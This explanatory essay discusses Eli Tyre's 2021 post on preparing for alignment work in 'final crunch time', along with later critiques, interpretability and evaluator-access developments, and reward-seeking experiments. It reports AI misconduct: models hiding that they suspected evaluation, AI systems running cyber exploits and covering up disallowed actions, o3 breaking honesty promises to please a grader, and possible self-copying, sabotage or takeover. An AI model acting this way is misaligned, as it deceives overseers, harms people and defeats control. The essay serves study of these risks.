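# Eli Tyre's "How do we prepare for final crunch time?"

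## The post and what it means by "final crunch time"

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Many people who do this work focus on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because a mistake in a system that powerful could be irreversible. Eli Tyre's short post *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* appeared on March 30, 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyre supposes that most alignment work will happen in the last few months or years before transformative AI arrives, and asks what people should do now so that whoever does that work is ready for it.

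Tyre has posted on LessWrong for years, on subjects as varied as brain preservation and the dosing schedule of COVID vaccines, and often frames posts as questions, as in this one. It first appeared on Tyre's blog, Musings and Rough Drafts, labeled "Brainstorming and first draft thoughts". A list of research skills ends in three question marks, Tyre calls some ideas about new software "probably bad", one sentence breaks off halfway through, and the last line is "Any more ideas?" That is fine in a brainstorm, but readers shouldn't take the post as a defense of a thesis. Even the assumption that most of the work comes at the end is a claim Tyre reported hearing from others and wanted to take seriously for this post.

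Tyre credited two sources of inspiration: something by Ruby Bloom, who works on the LessWrong site, and "the Paul Christiano episode" of the 80,000 Hours podcast, an interview show about careers and the world's biggest problems. Christiano, then an alignment researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had appeared on the show twice by 2021, and Tyre's phrase could refer to either interview. The second, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future civilisations* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), has at least one passage similar in spirit to Tyre's post. In it, Christiano described much of the past year's work as building up capacity, for instance with larger language models, until researchers could start to see the phenomena they were interested in. They had ideas about how to align strong systems and were waiting for systems strong enough to try them on.

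Tyre's areas of preparation are access to the leading AI systems, a more experimental style of research, knowledge of the relevant fields, research method, personal productivity and rest, skill at picking up new AI tools, and the steadiness to make hard decisions when the stakes are enormous. Tyre used the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) almost interchangeably. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. An AI might transform the economy without being AGI, if it still failed at things most people find easy, but this difference doesn't affect anything the post says.

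### From "crunch time" to "final crunch time"

Tyre uses "final crunch time" to mean the last stretch before transformative AI, lasting "a few months to a few years". Tyre distinguishes it from "crunch time", which the post defines as this century.

The plain version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was among the first people to work on what others now call alignment. Its most likely source is a set of videos answering questions from LessWrong readers. Readers sent in the questions in late 2009, and Yudkowsky filmed replies to the top ones on December 11, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One reader asked whether an intelligent person really had only two legitimate occupations: working on the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of intelligence greater than ours), or getting rich on Wall Street and giving the money to those who do. The reader also asked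 where this left Beethoven and science fiction.

Yudkowsky's answer was yes, "with a number of little details added". In a volunteer's *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, Yudkowsky calls the present "crunch time for the entire human species" and "the hour before the final exam", with everyone cramming as much as they can. Tyre later quoted slightly different, tighter wording, perhaps from another version of the same remarks. Yudkowsky guessed that this crunch time might last a decade or thirty years, which is short only compared with human history. Yudkowsky also said that people might not be able to feel it for more than an hour at a time.

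So by Yudkowsky's reckoning, crunch time had already lasted more than eleven years when Tyre posted. Tyre also changed the exam metaphor slightly. In Yudkowsky's version, humanity is studying, and the exam comes afterward. Tyre wrote of preparing now for "our eventual final exam" and then of doing well in the final years, as if those years were the exam. They are still a time of work, and under the post's assumption, most of the work happens then.

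Tyre said in December 2022 that readers had lost this distinction. Users had by then nominated the post for LessWrong's yearly review, in which they vote on which posts from an earlier year have held up. People who remembered the post tended to drop the word "final", which Tyre called predictable in retrospect, since only one sentence had distinguished the two terms. He minded that this lost Yudkowsky's point that the crunch has already begun. Someone who takes "crunch time" to mean a future emergency may well conclude that nothing is urgent yet, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky told the reader who asked about Beethoven.

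Tyre considered rewriting the piece as "How do we prepare for the AI endgame?", preferably before it went into a book, but the title stayed the same. To Tyre, "endgame" suggested the last moves of a grand strategy, with other players to cooperate and compete with. Tyre expected something more frantic, with people struggling to make sense of events and hack together a barely adequate solution, and "crunch time" conveys that better.

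Others have since used "endgame" and "crunch time" with their own meanings. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "endgame safety" for safety work that people leave until someone is building powerful AI. In *It's Crunch Time* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ajeya Cotra, who is known for forecasts of AI progress, uses "crunch time" for a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

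The post got a lukewarm reception in the review that prompted Tyre's second thoughts. Users nominated 452 posts, and the 149 that received at least one written review went on to the final ranking. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, which covers the votes of 238 people, lists Tyre's post 116th (numbered 115, because the list starts from zero). A forecast from the same year, *What 2026 looks like*, came ninth. The post did better on the forum itself, with 118 points and 30 comments, while none of Tyre's other questions from 2021 got more than 50 points. People evidently liked the question, but by the time of the vote fewer of them thought this list of answers was among the best things on the site, which seems about right given how Tyre had labeled it.

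### A crowd of decisions

Tyre defines "final crunch time" by counting backward from an event. In an analysis posted on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Rose Hadshar instead approached the phrase by asking what would make one period matter more than others.

Hadshar took people to use "crunch time" for a period when many of the important decisions that they can still influence fall close together. The decisions in question are those that affect how transformative AI turns out. They differ in importance and in how easily a given person can influence them. Someone one step away from the US president, for example, can influence decisions that a student can't. Nobody can influence a decision that someone has already made. The decisions might come early or late, and there might be few or many. They might also stop abruptly, for instance because AI systems have taken over and human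 choices no longer count.

Hadshar gave no examples of such decisions, so a commenter supplied some. One was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which a single engineer, a team or the management could have decided. The commenter also listed the choice of a reward function (the score a system learns to maximize in training), a company's decision to reveal or hide what a model can do, and what its staff do when a model starts behaving badly. The list included politicians, chip makers and the buying public too, so Hadshar's crunch time involves many people besides the alignment researchers Tyre was writing for.

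A more basic difference is that Tyre's final crunch time is guaranteed to exist if transformative AI ever arrives, because there will always have been a last few years before the arrival. Hadshar's crunch time might never happen, and it doesn't have to come right at the end. Suppose one company settles on a way of training its systems, every competitor copies it, and ten years later that method produces transformative AI. The most important decisions could then have been made long before Tyre's period begins, and the people working very hard during that period could influence only what those decisions had left open.

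Hadshar still saw uses for the concept. It can signal that people should switch from building up skills and position to pursuing direct effects. It also summarizes a lot of scattered news about the world in two words. And if things ever do get that urgent, a shared term would help many people coordinate.

Most of the analysis, though, is about how the concept can fail. One difficulty is that "a concentrated period" covers cases with little in common. It could last a day or five years, and it could involve one actor making one decision or thousands of people making thousands. Tyre's own range of a few months to a few years has some of the same problem. People would drop everything if they expected crunch time to last three months, but they could still train someone new if they expected three years.

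There may also be no single peak. The most important decisions may already have been made, or they may come in several clusters. People may also lose influence gradually as AI systems take control of more things. Peaks may also fall at different times for different people. Hadshar doubted that the timing would differ wildly between individuals, but thought government staff and AI company staff could easily be on different schedules. A law might have to pass two years before the systems it governs exist, so the legislators' crunch would end before the engineers' had properly started. Hadshar suggested using the term within one field at a time, such as AI policy in Washington or a given research program.

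The last group of problems concerns whether people can tell that crunch time has begun. Hadshar contrasted a world where a person's probability that it has begun jumps from 5 percent to 65 percent with one where it hovers at 48 percent indefinitely. The concept is useful in the first world, but in the second people never get a clear signal to change what they are doing, and a peak that nobody recognizes with enough confidence is no help to them. Hadshar had several reasons to expect the second. The key facts may be private to one company, people have incentives to see things a certain way, and there was no agreed list of signs to watch for. Hadshar knew of no work on what those signs would be, and told one commenter that the job needed a research team more than an extra section in a blog post. People will also disagree, since those who expect transformative AI very soon presumably think crunch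 time has started or is over.

Hadshar advised drawing up plans for particular events and keeping them ready, since such plans are useful whether or not the events happen close together. Several of Tyre's suggestions, such as better working habits, are also useful either way.

If people are going to switch modes together, someone has to give the signal. In a comment on Tyre's post, Chris Leong asked who should declare crunch time, in what situations, and how far ahead of the end. Leong also asked whether there should be levels of crunch time and whether a declaration could do harm, for example by drawing unwanted attention. Leong worried that unless people settle these questions beforehand, they will spend far too much of their remaining time arguing about whether to start.

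Those questions matter a good deal. Another commenter, for example, suggested a network of people with useful skills or money who would carry on with their ordinary lives and turn to alignment only once crunch time was official. That scheme can't work without a signal its members trust. If the alarm were false, people would give up jobs and savings for nothing, and fewer of them would answer the next one. If it came late, they would lose months the scheme was meant to use. No organization is an obvious choice to sound the alarm. The AI companies know most about their own systems, but they have commercial reasons to play the news down or exaggerate it.

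### Has it begun?

One person who replied to Tyre's 2022 comment saw no problem with the name and reasoned that if 2010 was crunch time, then it must already be final crunch time. The commenter added, "If you have an alarm, please ring it."

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum said there was a good chance that "we're entering crunch time", which only makes sense if crunch time is the last stretch and not the whole era, as it is for Yudkowsky. Its reasons included forecasts that powerful AI would arrive sooner, heavy spending on data centers, AI companies' growing internal use of their own models, and OpenAI's o1, a new type of model that does better by computing for longer before it answers. The growing internal use fits Hadshar's point about private information, since outsiders see little of what a model does inside the company that built it.

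In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months after December 2026. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, and if AI that does AI research leads quickly to transformative AI, then December 2026 falls well within Tyre's window of a few months to a few years. Both conditions are very uncertain, because a company's target is not a forecast, and even a very good automated researcher might need years of experiments, chips and electricity to change the world on an industrial scale.

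So it is reasonable to take seriously the idea that final crunch time has begun, but no evidence available in December 2026 could settle the matter. Tyre defines the period by counting back from the arrival of transformative AI, so its beginning depends on when it ends. December 2026 is in final crunch time if transformative AI arrives in 2029, but not if progress stalls and it arrives in 2045, even though the models and test scores available in December 2026 are the same in both cases. The end may also be hard to date, because a change on the scale of the industrial revolution takes time to show up, and people could still be disputing whether transformative AI had arrived some time after it had.

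For Leong's questions, this means that a declaration of final crunch time has to rest on something people can observe at the time. Cotra's version of crunch time is a better candidate than Tyre's, because a company can measure how much AI is speeding up its own research. People also have to act on a probability, and how high it needs to be depends on the preparation. Fixing bad sleep is worth it even if final crunch time is probably decades off, but quitting a job and moving across the world to join a research team requires more confidence that it is near. Leong's idea of different levels fits this better than a single alarm would.

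## The claim that most alignment work will be done at the end

The reason behind Tyre's premise is simple: until the last stretch, researchers won't know what systems they have to align. Getting from there to Tyre's question about preparation takes a longer argument:

1. Alignment work close to the deadline has a clearer target, because the systems exist by then and researchers can test ideas on them.
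2. The last stretch will leave enough time, people and influence to do the work.
3. So people will do most of the work then.
4. So the main job now is to equip whoever will do it.

Even if most alignment work is done at the end, the main job now may not be to equip the people who will do it. "Most of the work" refers to hours, and a few early hours can determine how much the later ones are worth. Suppose ten researchers show that one way of training AI makes systems much harder to oversee, and the companies drop it. Years later, a thousand people spend the final stretch aligning the systems that the companies built instead. The ten did a tiny share of the work, but they determined what kind of systems the thousand had to align. Hadshar's point that the biggest decisions may come well before the end also applies here.

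### What is worth doing late

The case for waiting is older than Tyre's post. Toby Ord, a philosopher, asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when an hour of work against existential risks (threats of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) does the most good. Ord thought that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI wasn't the biggest risk, or that the work addressed an unimportant part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. The researcher couldn't have known any of this, but could have waited until it was easier to tell.

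Ord argued that some kinds of work are worth more when done early, so he didn't conclude that everyone should wait. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a movement is heading the wrong way and correcting it. Another is self-improvement, such as education, better time management or gaining political influence, since people who improve early have longer to use what they gain. A third is growth, which means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thought that money in the bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades, while an hour spent recruiting people to a young movement could well produce a hundred hours of work.

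The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and a long chain of research may be similar. Ord was least certain about this reason. The business examples Ord knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, which is little help to someone planning decades ahead.

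Ord also roughly estimated the size of these effects. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, and that early work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, which Ord doesn't make entirely clear, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred times as much as an hour of technical research. These are one philosopher's guesses, made without a model, and Ord thought that quantitative models might improve on them.

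They are also guesses about 2014. Ord was working from a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers, so most of the risk from AI seemed to be 25 to 35 years off. He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, which ended in 2024, and leaving more of the direct research for later. Some of the uncertainty in his example has also gone. Most people who would act on Tyre's post have already settled on AI as the risk to work on, though they don't know which alignment work will help. So the penalty for doing research now is probably much smaller than tenfold, but nobody knows how much smaller.

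Most of Tyre's list is self-improvement in Ord's sense: knowledge, research method, working habits, and steadiness under pressure. Ord only counted improvements that last and need little upkeep. Skill with one AI tool fails that test because the tool may be obsolete within a year, so Tyre was right to stress picking up new tools quickly. Access to the leading systems is closer to what Ord called general purpose resources, such as money and influence, which hold their value because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

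Tyre's list has very little on growth or course setting, the two kinds of early work that Ord gave the tenfold bonus. Someone who accepted Ord's analysis would practice for the final years, but also recruit people and keep checking whether the field was going in a sensible direction. They would do some early research too, which Ord allowed for where it helps establish whether a risk is real, makes the subject respectable to academics, or gives donors and recruits something concrete to support.

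In a comment on Tyre's post, Donald Hobson questioned its premise, doubting that stronger models make good alignment work easier to recognize. Hobson thought progress in alignment itself would make it easier, and that this progress needn't come from more powerful AI.

This seems half right. A powerful model does reveal problems that a weak one can't have. For example, a system that can't tell a test from real use can't behave better just for the test. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, researchers found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Nobody could have studied that in a model too simple to suspect a test. But researchers can see a problem clearly without knowing whether a proposed solution is any good,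 and Hobson's doubt about that still stands.

### Whether the last stretch is long enough

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can check what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AGI's source code until that code exists. But Byrnes rejects moving resources from present to future research on the grounds that future researchers will know more. They will, but they will also be in a terrible hurry, because if they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will.

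Adding people can't make up for a lack of time, because many things take a certain amount of calendar time. Byrnes expects this to be especially true of conceptual research, where researchers are trying to become less confused about the problem. Supporting tools also take time to design, build and debug. New staff need training, and an organization that hires very fast ends up with people who know less and are less skilled.

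A made-up example shows how strict this limit is. Suppose a solution needs five pieces of research, each of which takes a year and depends on the result of the one before. Ten people would need five years, and so would ten thousand, because nobody can start a step until the previous one is finished. If final crunch time lasts two years, the project fails unless somebody has finished the first three steps beforehand. If ten people do those steps in three years and a thousand people then do the other two, the early group contributes 30 of the 2,030 person-years, or about 1.5 percent. The premise that most of the work is done at the end is true in this example, but the project would have failed if the ten had spent those three years only on preparing for the end.

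Nobody knows how long the real chain is, and much of the disagreement is about its length. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that rushing to the end might make sense if researchers already had alignment methods known to work at a larger scale, but they have no such methods. Two crowded years might be enough to scale up a known method, but are unlikely to be enough to develop several new ideas that build on each other. Ord's business examples suggest shorter chains, but a business project usually starts with a fairly clear idea of the product.

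A finished idea also has to reach the people who can use it. Byrnes mentions evolution and plate tectonics, whose acceptance depended in part on stubborn opponents dying. That comparison is a bit too gloomy, since only the people who decide how to build a few AI systems have to accept a safety idea. But they have commercial reasons to resist an idea that would delay a product.

A bigger problem for the premise is that the AI's design is hard to change late. Early hints about safety can steer developers toward one kind of system over another, but once everyone knows a path to AGI and it is nearly complete, a different approach would struggle to catch up. Byrnes imagines a researcher at that point whose early version of AGI reliably deceives people. The researcher may have no idea how to stop it, or an apparent fix may only make the system better at not getting caught. The right answer may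 also be to throw out the approach and start again, when there is no time to do so.

Yudkowsky predicted in the comments on Tyre's post that people who postpone the work now will later say it is too late for basic research. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, replied that the post wasn't arguing for delay. Arnold is right, since the post doesn't tell anyone to stop what they are doing. But Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on what Tyre meant, because preparation takes time that could go into research, and people who keep hearing that most of the work will happen later may use that as a reason not to begin.

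### What happened to interpretability

Yudkowsky's prediction now has a partial test. Interpretability researchers try to read what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside these networks, which is among the most basic kinds of alignment research. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

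One reason was that other ways of watching AI systems may be getting worse. Developers often check a model by reading its outputs and its written reasoning, which only works if the model writes its reasoning down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was that AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. To explain such incidents, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

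The old goal had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of the model describes in words a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the snapshot. It doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

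This method fits the premise fairly well because it needs a model that can already write a sensible description. But the researchers' checks included other interpretability techniques, which people had to develop first.

Yudkowsky's prediction fits less well. A leading team did move from basic research to work with a quicker payoff as AI became more powerful. But it had worked on the basic research for years, rather than postponing it, and had found a complete account very hard to get. It also moved because help was needed with present problems, not because time had run out. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well. The shift toward work with a quicker payoff therefore probably isn't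 limited to one company.

Both teams may have changed course at a bad time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on reading networks directly. Researchers had found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames the apparent mixing on ordinary flaws in early network designs, made worse by weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model had seemed interpretable, but improving the design, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of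 language models, found that individual neurons do work that people can describe concisely and predict.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, full understanding is closer than it seemed to the teams that stopped pursuing it. That would be a good reason to keep some people on slow research even when urgent work is piling up, because researchers who are struggling can't easily tell whether the goal is out of reach or a few years away.

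### If AI systems do the work

Byrnes was mostly thinking about people, who are slow to hire and train. But as Cotra pointed out in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI for more of their safety work as it improves. In Cotra's version of the plan, AI first automates most AI research. Companies then move as much AI labor as they can from making AI more powerful to protecting people from it. That work includes using each generation of AI to help people align and control the next, finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and preparing defenses against engineered diseases.

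Cotra thinks vastly superhuman AI might come only 12 months after AI research is automated, and would much prefer that the transition take ten years or more. So Byrnes's time limits still matter, but faster labor would ease some of them.

AI would help most with hiring, because a company could run many copies of a trained AI without interviewing or teaching each one. Outsiders, though, might not be able to afford the computing power, or the best models might not be for sale. Building tools should also go much faster, since AI is particularly good at writing software.

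AI's effect on serial research depends on what the steps consist of. To fit five one-year steps into two years, AI has to make each step two and a half times as fast. If each step is a single chain of thought, running more copies of the AI won't do that, but faster thinking will. If three months of every step is waiting that no AI can shorten, perhaps for a long experiment or for people to check the result, the waiting takes up 15 of the 24 months. AI then has to do the other 45 months of work in nine, which is five times as fast. If the waiting is six months per step, it adds up to 30 months, which is more than the two years available however fast AI does the rest.

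Persuading people would be harder to speed up. AI could write clearer explanations and collect evidence faster, but company leaders and officials would still need time to understand the argument and decide whether to believe it. They would also have good reason to distrust an argument that came from the systems whose safety was in question.

Changing a design late might not get easier either, because competitors would speed up too. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when this period begins. If AI makes ten years of progress happen in one, a company that stops for a month to rebuild its system falls as far behind as it would have in ten months at the old pace.

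Faster labor also wouldn't solve the problem of fixes that only hide the fault, and could make it worse, since AI systems could produce far more proposals than people can properly check. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to do safety research badly. Cotra worries that people will either check everything, which slows the work down, or stop checking and hand the AI the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust, but the plan needs a window of at least six months to a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, there would be no time to use it. The plan would also fail if the first systems were very good at making AI more powerful but poor at everything else.

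Cotra thinks the most likely failure is simply that companies won't move enough labor to safety. A company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors are close behind and it hasn't committed to a specific number.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued for speeding things up. With three leading companies, one of them focused on safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight companies and the share might be an eighth, so it could be better to start sooner. But if a company puts a tenth of a percent of its AI labor into safety, the number of companies hardly matters. Byrnes also objects more generally that bringing the endgame forward is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for the years that are skipped.

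If AI will do much of the late work, the most valuable things for people to do early are those that AI will be worst at or that can't be sped up. Cotra's clearest example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time. In alignment, the equivalent might be getting companies to commit to using a share of AI labor for safety. Cotra doubts that a large company can change direction abruptly in the middle of a race, and would like that share to rise steadily beforehand.

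## Preparing the research: access, methods, knowledge and tools

### Getting inside

Tyre put access first because nobody can align a system they can't access. Tyre wanted alignment researchers to be at the cutting edge of AI, and also in a position where companies would build their work into the systems they deploy. A researcher can easily be at the cutting edge without being in that position.

Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, argued in the comments that researchers have to be inside the lab before other people see the deadline. This is plausible, because a company that thinks it is close to transformative AI will worry more about spies and leaks, and its staff will have less time to train newcomers. Someone who joined five years earlier will already have colleagues who trust them.

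In autumn 2026, though, visible danger helped outsiders gain access to AI companies. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

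Evaluators had wanted this because outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for attempts to undermine human control, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that long before release, a misaligned model could set up unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's monitoring, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

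Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so METR would see the material and publish its conclusions. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the reports of the six METR staff. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

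Those are better terms than METR had before. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it didn't do so and redacted nothing. But a company with the right to redact can still withhold a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR that the evidence supports those conclusions.

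OpenAI's arrangements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. It signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions.

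Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks for its assessment of OpenAI, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. For Tyre's purposes, this may be the most serious restriction, because the systems that matter most in final crunch time may well be ones the public has never used. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

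The evaluators have mostly received the first half of what Tyre wanted. They can look at the systems, and a damning report might push a company to change something, but they have no say in how the company trains its next model. Goodfire, the interpretability company, comes closest to the second half, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may be, but contract work is one way for an outsider's method to end up in a deployed system.

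Turner's advice still makes sense. Outsiders can get in late, but the company decides who comes, what they see and for how long, and six weeks is short even for final crunch time.

### From theory to tinkering

In 2021 Tyre thought most alignment work was abstract for two reasons. One was that researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on. The other was a belief that training a system to stop doing something bad may leave its aims unchanged, in which case it may move to the nearest bad strategy that developers haven't blocked, perhaps one they can't recognize. Some people who expect this want a theory of intelligence and alignment as rigorous as a mathematical proof.

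Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, objected that much of the work was already concrete. Tyre had mentioned experiments by the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, but thought they were very different from the quick tinkering that final crunch time would allow. By then researchers would have systems similar in design to the ones they had to align, and smart enough to go wrong in creative ways. Tyre also thought that even if alignment turned out to require deep theory, theory often follows practical skill.

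Tyre imagined a setup with a sandbox, a "meta AI" and a theorem prover. In the sandbox, researchers could quickly build different kinds of AI, train them in different ways, and use interpretability tools to study the resulting thinking and behavior. The meta AI would observe all these experiments and look for general principles of alignment that people had missed. It might also design new experiments to test its ideas. The theorem prover would then turn the principles into exact criteria for judging AI designs.

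An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI comes fairly close to the sandbox. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was doing what people wanted or what it expected the grader to reward, which nobody can tell by watching because the two are usually the same.

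To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For the late version of o3, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

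The gap is more informative than either rate because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them than the early version had before. The researchers also tested coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. The models increasingly favored the grader's supposed preferences over other people's. Their leanings changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

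Other models may not behave this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't settle the question, and Olmo may have had too little of the training for the effect to appear. Only people with access to OpenAI's intermediate versions can repeat the experiment on o3, which is another reason Tyre was right to put access first.

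This is the kind of work Tyre hoped for, but it also supports people who distrust patches. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model trained to stop some bad behavior may only learn what graders reward in that setting. Training it in more settings may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards can score as well as an aligned one.

In December, a team including Alexander Meinke, who had also worked on the o3 experiment, published a mathematical theory of such training in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks. Variety alone may therefore not make models trustworthy, because guessing what the grader will reward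 helps on nearly every task, unlike a trick for sorting lists, which helps only when there are lists to sort.

A related theory came from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Starting from reinforcement learning, they arrived at the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form it is:

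Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the answer's score, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing at the grader's wishes. Those answers are right 60 percent of the time, and the other half are right 40 percent of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the average score is 0.5. If training makes answers more likely in proportion to their scores, the share of answers that involve guessing rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. The guessing isn't rewarded directly, but it spreads because it tends to accompany right answers. Real training is messier, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked what happened in the language models they trained.

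The experiments came in July and the theory by December, which is roughly the order Tyre had in mind. But Tyre imagined a meta AI finding the pattern, and the December theory is credited to seven researchers from four organizations. The theory also falls short of a general principle for aligning a system, since it explains how traits spread.

Work on theorem proving has gone further. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. According to their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

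But proving a program memory-safe is very different from proving an AI aligned. Memory safety can be defined exactly. Roughly, it means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it may use. A proof checker can test every step of a proof against that definition and the rules of the programming language. Even so, each guarantee is limited. One covers single-threaded test programs built from a particular library, on inputs up to a set size.

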